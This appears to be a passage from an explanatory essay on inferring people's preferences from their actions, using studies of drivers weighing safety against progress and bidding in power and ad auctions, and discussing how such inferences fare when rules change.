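Suppose the driver waits and the other car speeds up. Let w be her weight on safety and 1 − w her weight on progress. If she is best-responding to what the other driver does, as in a Nash equilibrium, w must be at least 0.39. If she is an optimist who compares only the best possible result of each action, w must be at least 0.35. If she is a pessimist who compares only the worst possible results, she would wait whatever her weights are, so we can't infer anything about them from her waiting.

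Sarkar and colleagues found weights that explained every action in all three settings, whichever of these models they assumed, so the fit can't help an observer choose between the models. The result is also a little surprising, because no weights would make a pessimist turn in the example. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that solving the optimist's and pessimist's problems approximately may have made it easier to find a solution.

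They also tried a satisficing rule inspired by Simon. Under this rule, a driver judges an action by its progress if its safety score is above a threshold, and by its safety otherwise. The rule failed to explain many actions. With best-responding drivers, it could explain 68% of actions at the intersection, 97% at the roundabout and all of them at the crosswalk. With optimists and pessimists, it could explain between 57% and 72%. An observer learns more from a rule that can fail to explain actions, because the actions it does explain are then some evidence for it.

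The inferred weights tended to be extreme, as if most drivers cared almost entirely about safety or almost entirely about progress. The method probably exaggerates this, because when many weights fit, it picks those that give the chosen action the highest score. In the example, any w from 0.39 to 1 explains why a best-responding driver waited, and the method picks 1. It would have picked 0 if she had turned. The safety thresholds varied less with speed than the weights did, so they are more plausible as a lasting feature of what drivers want.

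Sarkar and colleagues then used a driver's speed and situation to predict her weights or threshold in new encounters, and used these to predict her action. Estimating what drivers want in this way gave better predictions than assuming they weigh safety and progress equally. This held under every model of drivers' reasoning the researchers tried, including Nash equilibrium, several level-k models and a leader-follower model.

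Sarkar and colleagues estimated the rewards separately under each model, so the rewards could make up for some of what each model got wrong. Equal weights are also an easy standard to beat. These results are therefore weak evidence that the choice of behavioural model matters less than Tian and colleagues found. The two studies are consistent if several models can predict driving reasonably well while giving different estimates of what drivers want.

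Newer traffic research has focused more on simulating drivers than on inferring their motives. In *EvoQRE*, Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026) fitted a quantal response model and estimated higher precision for highway merging than for left turns across traffic. This is consistent with the laboratory finding that precision falls in harder games, but the study is preliminary and does not infer rewards.

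### Predicting behaviour after the rules change

An observer can often predict more of the same behaviour even after inferring the wrong reward. The small power company will go on asking $50 for 100 megawatt-hours whether its cost is $48 or its trader misjudges her rivals. The two explanations lead to different predictions when a regulator changes the rules.

Suppose the regulator caps the price at $40. The company can produce at most 100 megawatt-hours, and each still costs it $30. Once the trader can't ask for more than $40, she has no reason to hold any power back, so her mistake about her rivals no longer affects her offer and the company offers all 100. An observer who assumed equilibrium and applied the formula to the whole schedule would mistake the effect of her error for a rise in cost. He would infer that the company's cost increases with output and passes $40 at about 56 megawatt-hours.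 He would predict that it will produce no more than that, and might advise against the cap because he expected it to cause shortages.

Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated mergers with their model and found that those that make bidding more sophisticated can make the market more efficient, even though fewer companies then compete. An equilibrium model assumes that small companies already bid as well as they can, so a regulator who relied on it alone would count the loss of competition but miss the gain from better traders.

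A self-driving car may act directly on the inferred reward. If its designers assume that everyone reasons one step, they may conclude that main-lane drivers care a lot about safety, and program the car to merge, expecting them to brake. If those drivers actually put progress first and count on merging cars to wait, neither they nor the car will give way.

A change of rules can also change how well people reason. The telephone and electricity studies both began soon after governments opened the markets, when managers had little experience of competing in them. Behaviour later moved closer to equilibrium. An economist predicting the effect of a new auction rule may therefore need different models for the first and fifth years, and a depth of reasoning estimated under the old rules might not fit either year.

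One response to this uncertainty is to predict a range. Nekipelov and colleagues cite earlier work by Haile and Tamer on auctions with rising bids. That work assumes little more than that people never bid above their value and don't let a rival win at a price they would have been willing to beat. If someone stops at $50 and the item sells for $80, her value is between about $50 and $80. Nekipelov and colleagues note that such ranges are often very wide.

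A range of possible values can still settle some questions. If the observer allows $10 of regret, the advertiser with 100 clicks a day values each click at between $1.50 and $3.50. Suppose Bing sets a new minimum price per click, and she would still get 100 clicks if she paid it. She could make mistakes under the new rule too, so the observer should again allow $10 of regret, or 10 cents per click. She might then stay when a click costs up to 10 cents more than it is worth to her, or leave when it is worth up to 10 cents more than it costs. The observer can then be confident that she will stay if the minimum is below $1.40 and leave if it is above $3.60, but he can't tell what she will do between those prices. With a single estimate of $2.50, he would have predicted her choice at every price, including many at which the data don't support a prediction.

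The range depends on how much regret he allows. If he lets the advertiser fall 40% short of the best available profit, as the worst listings on Bing did, he can conclude from the same two alternative bids only that a click is worth at least $1.23 to her, with no upper limit. The observer therefore needs evidence about how large people's mistakes usually are. He is most likely to find it where someone has recorded their true costs or values separately, as in the Texas cost data or a laboratory auction with assigned values.
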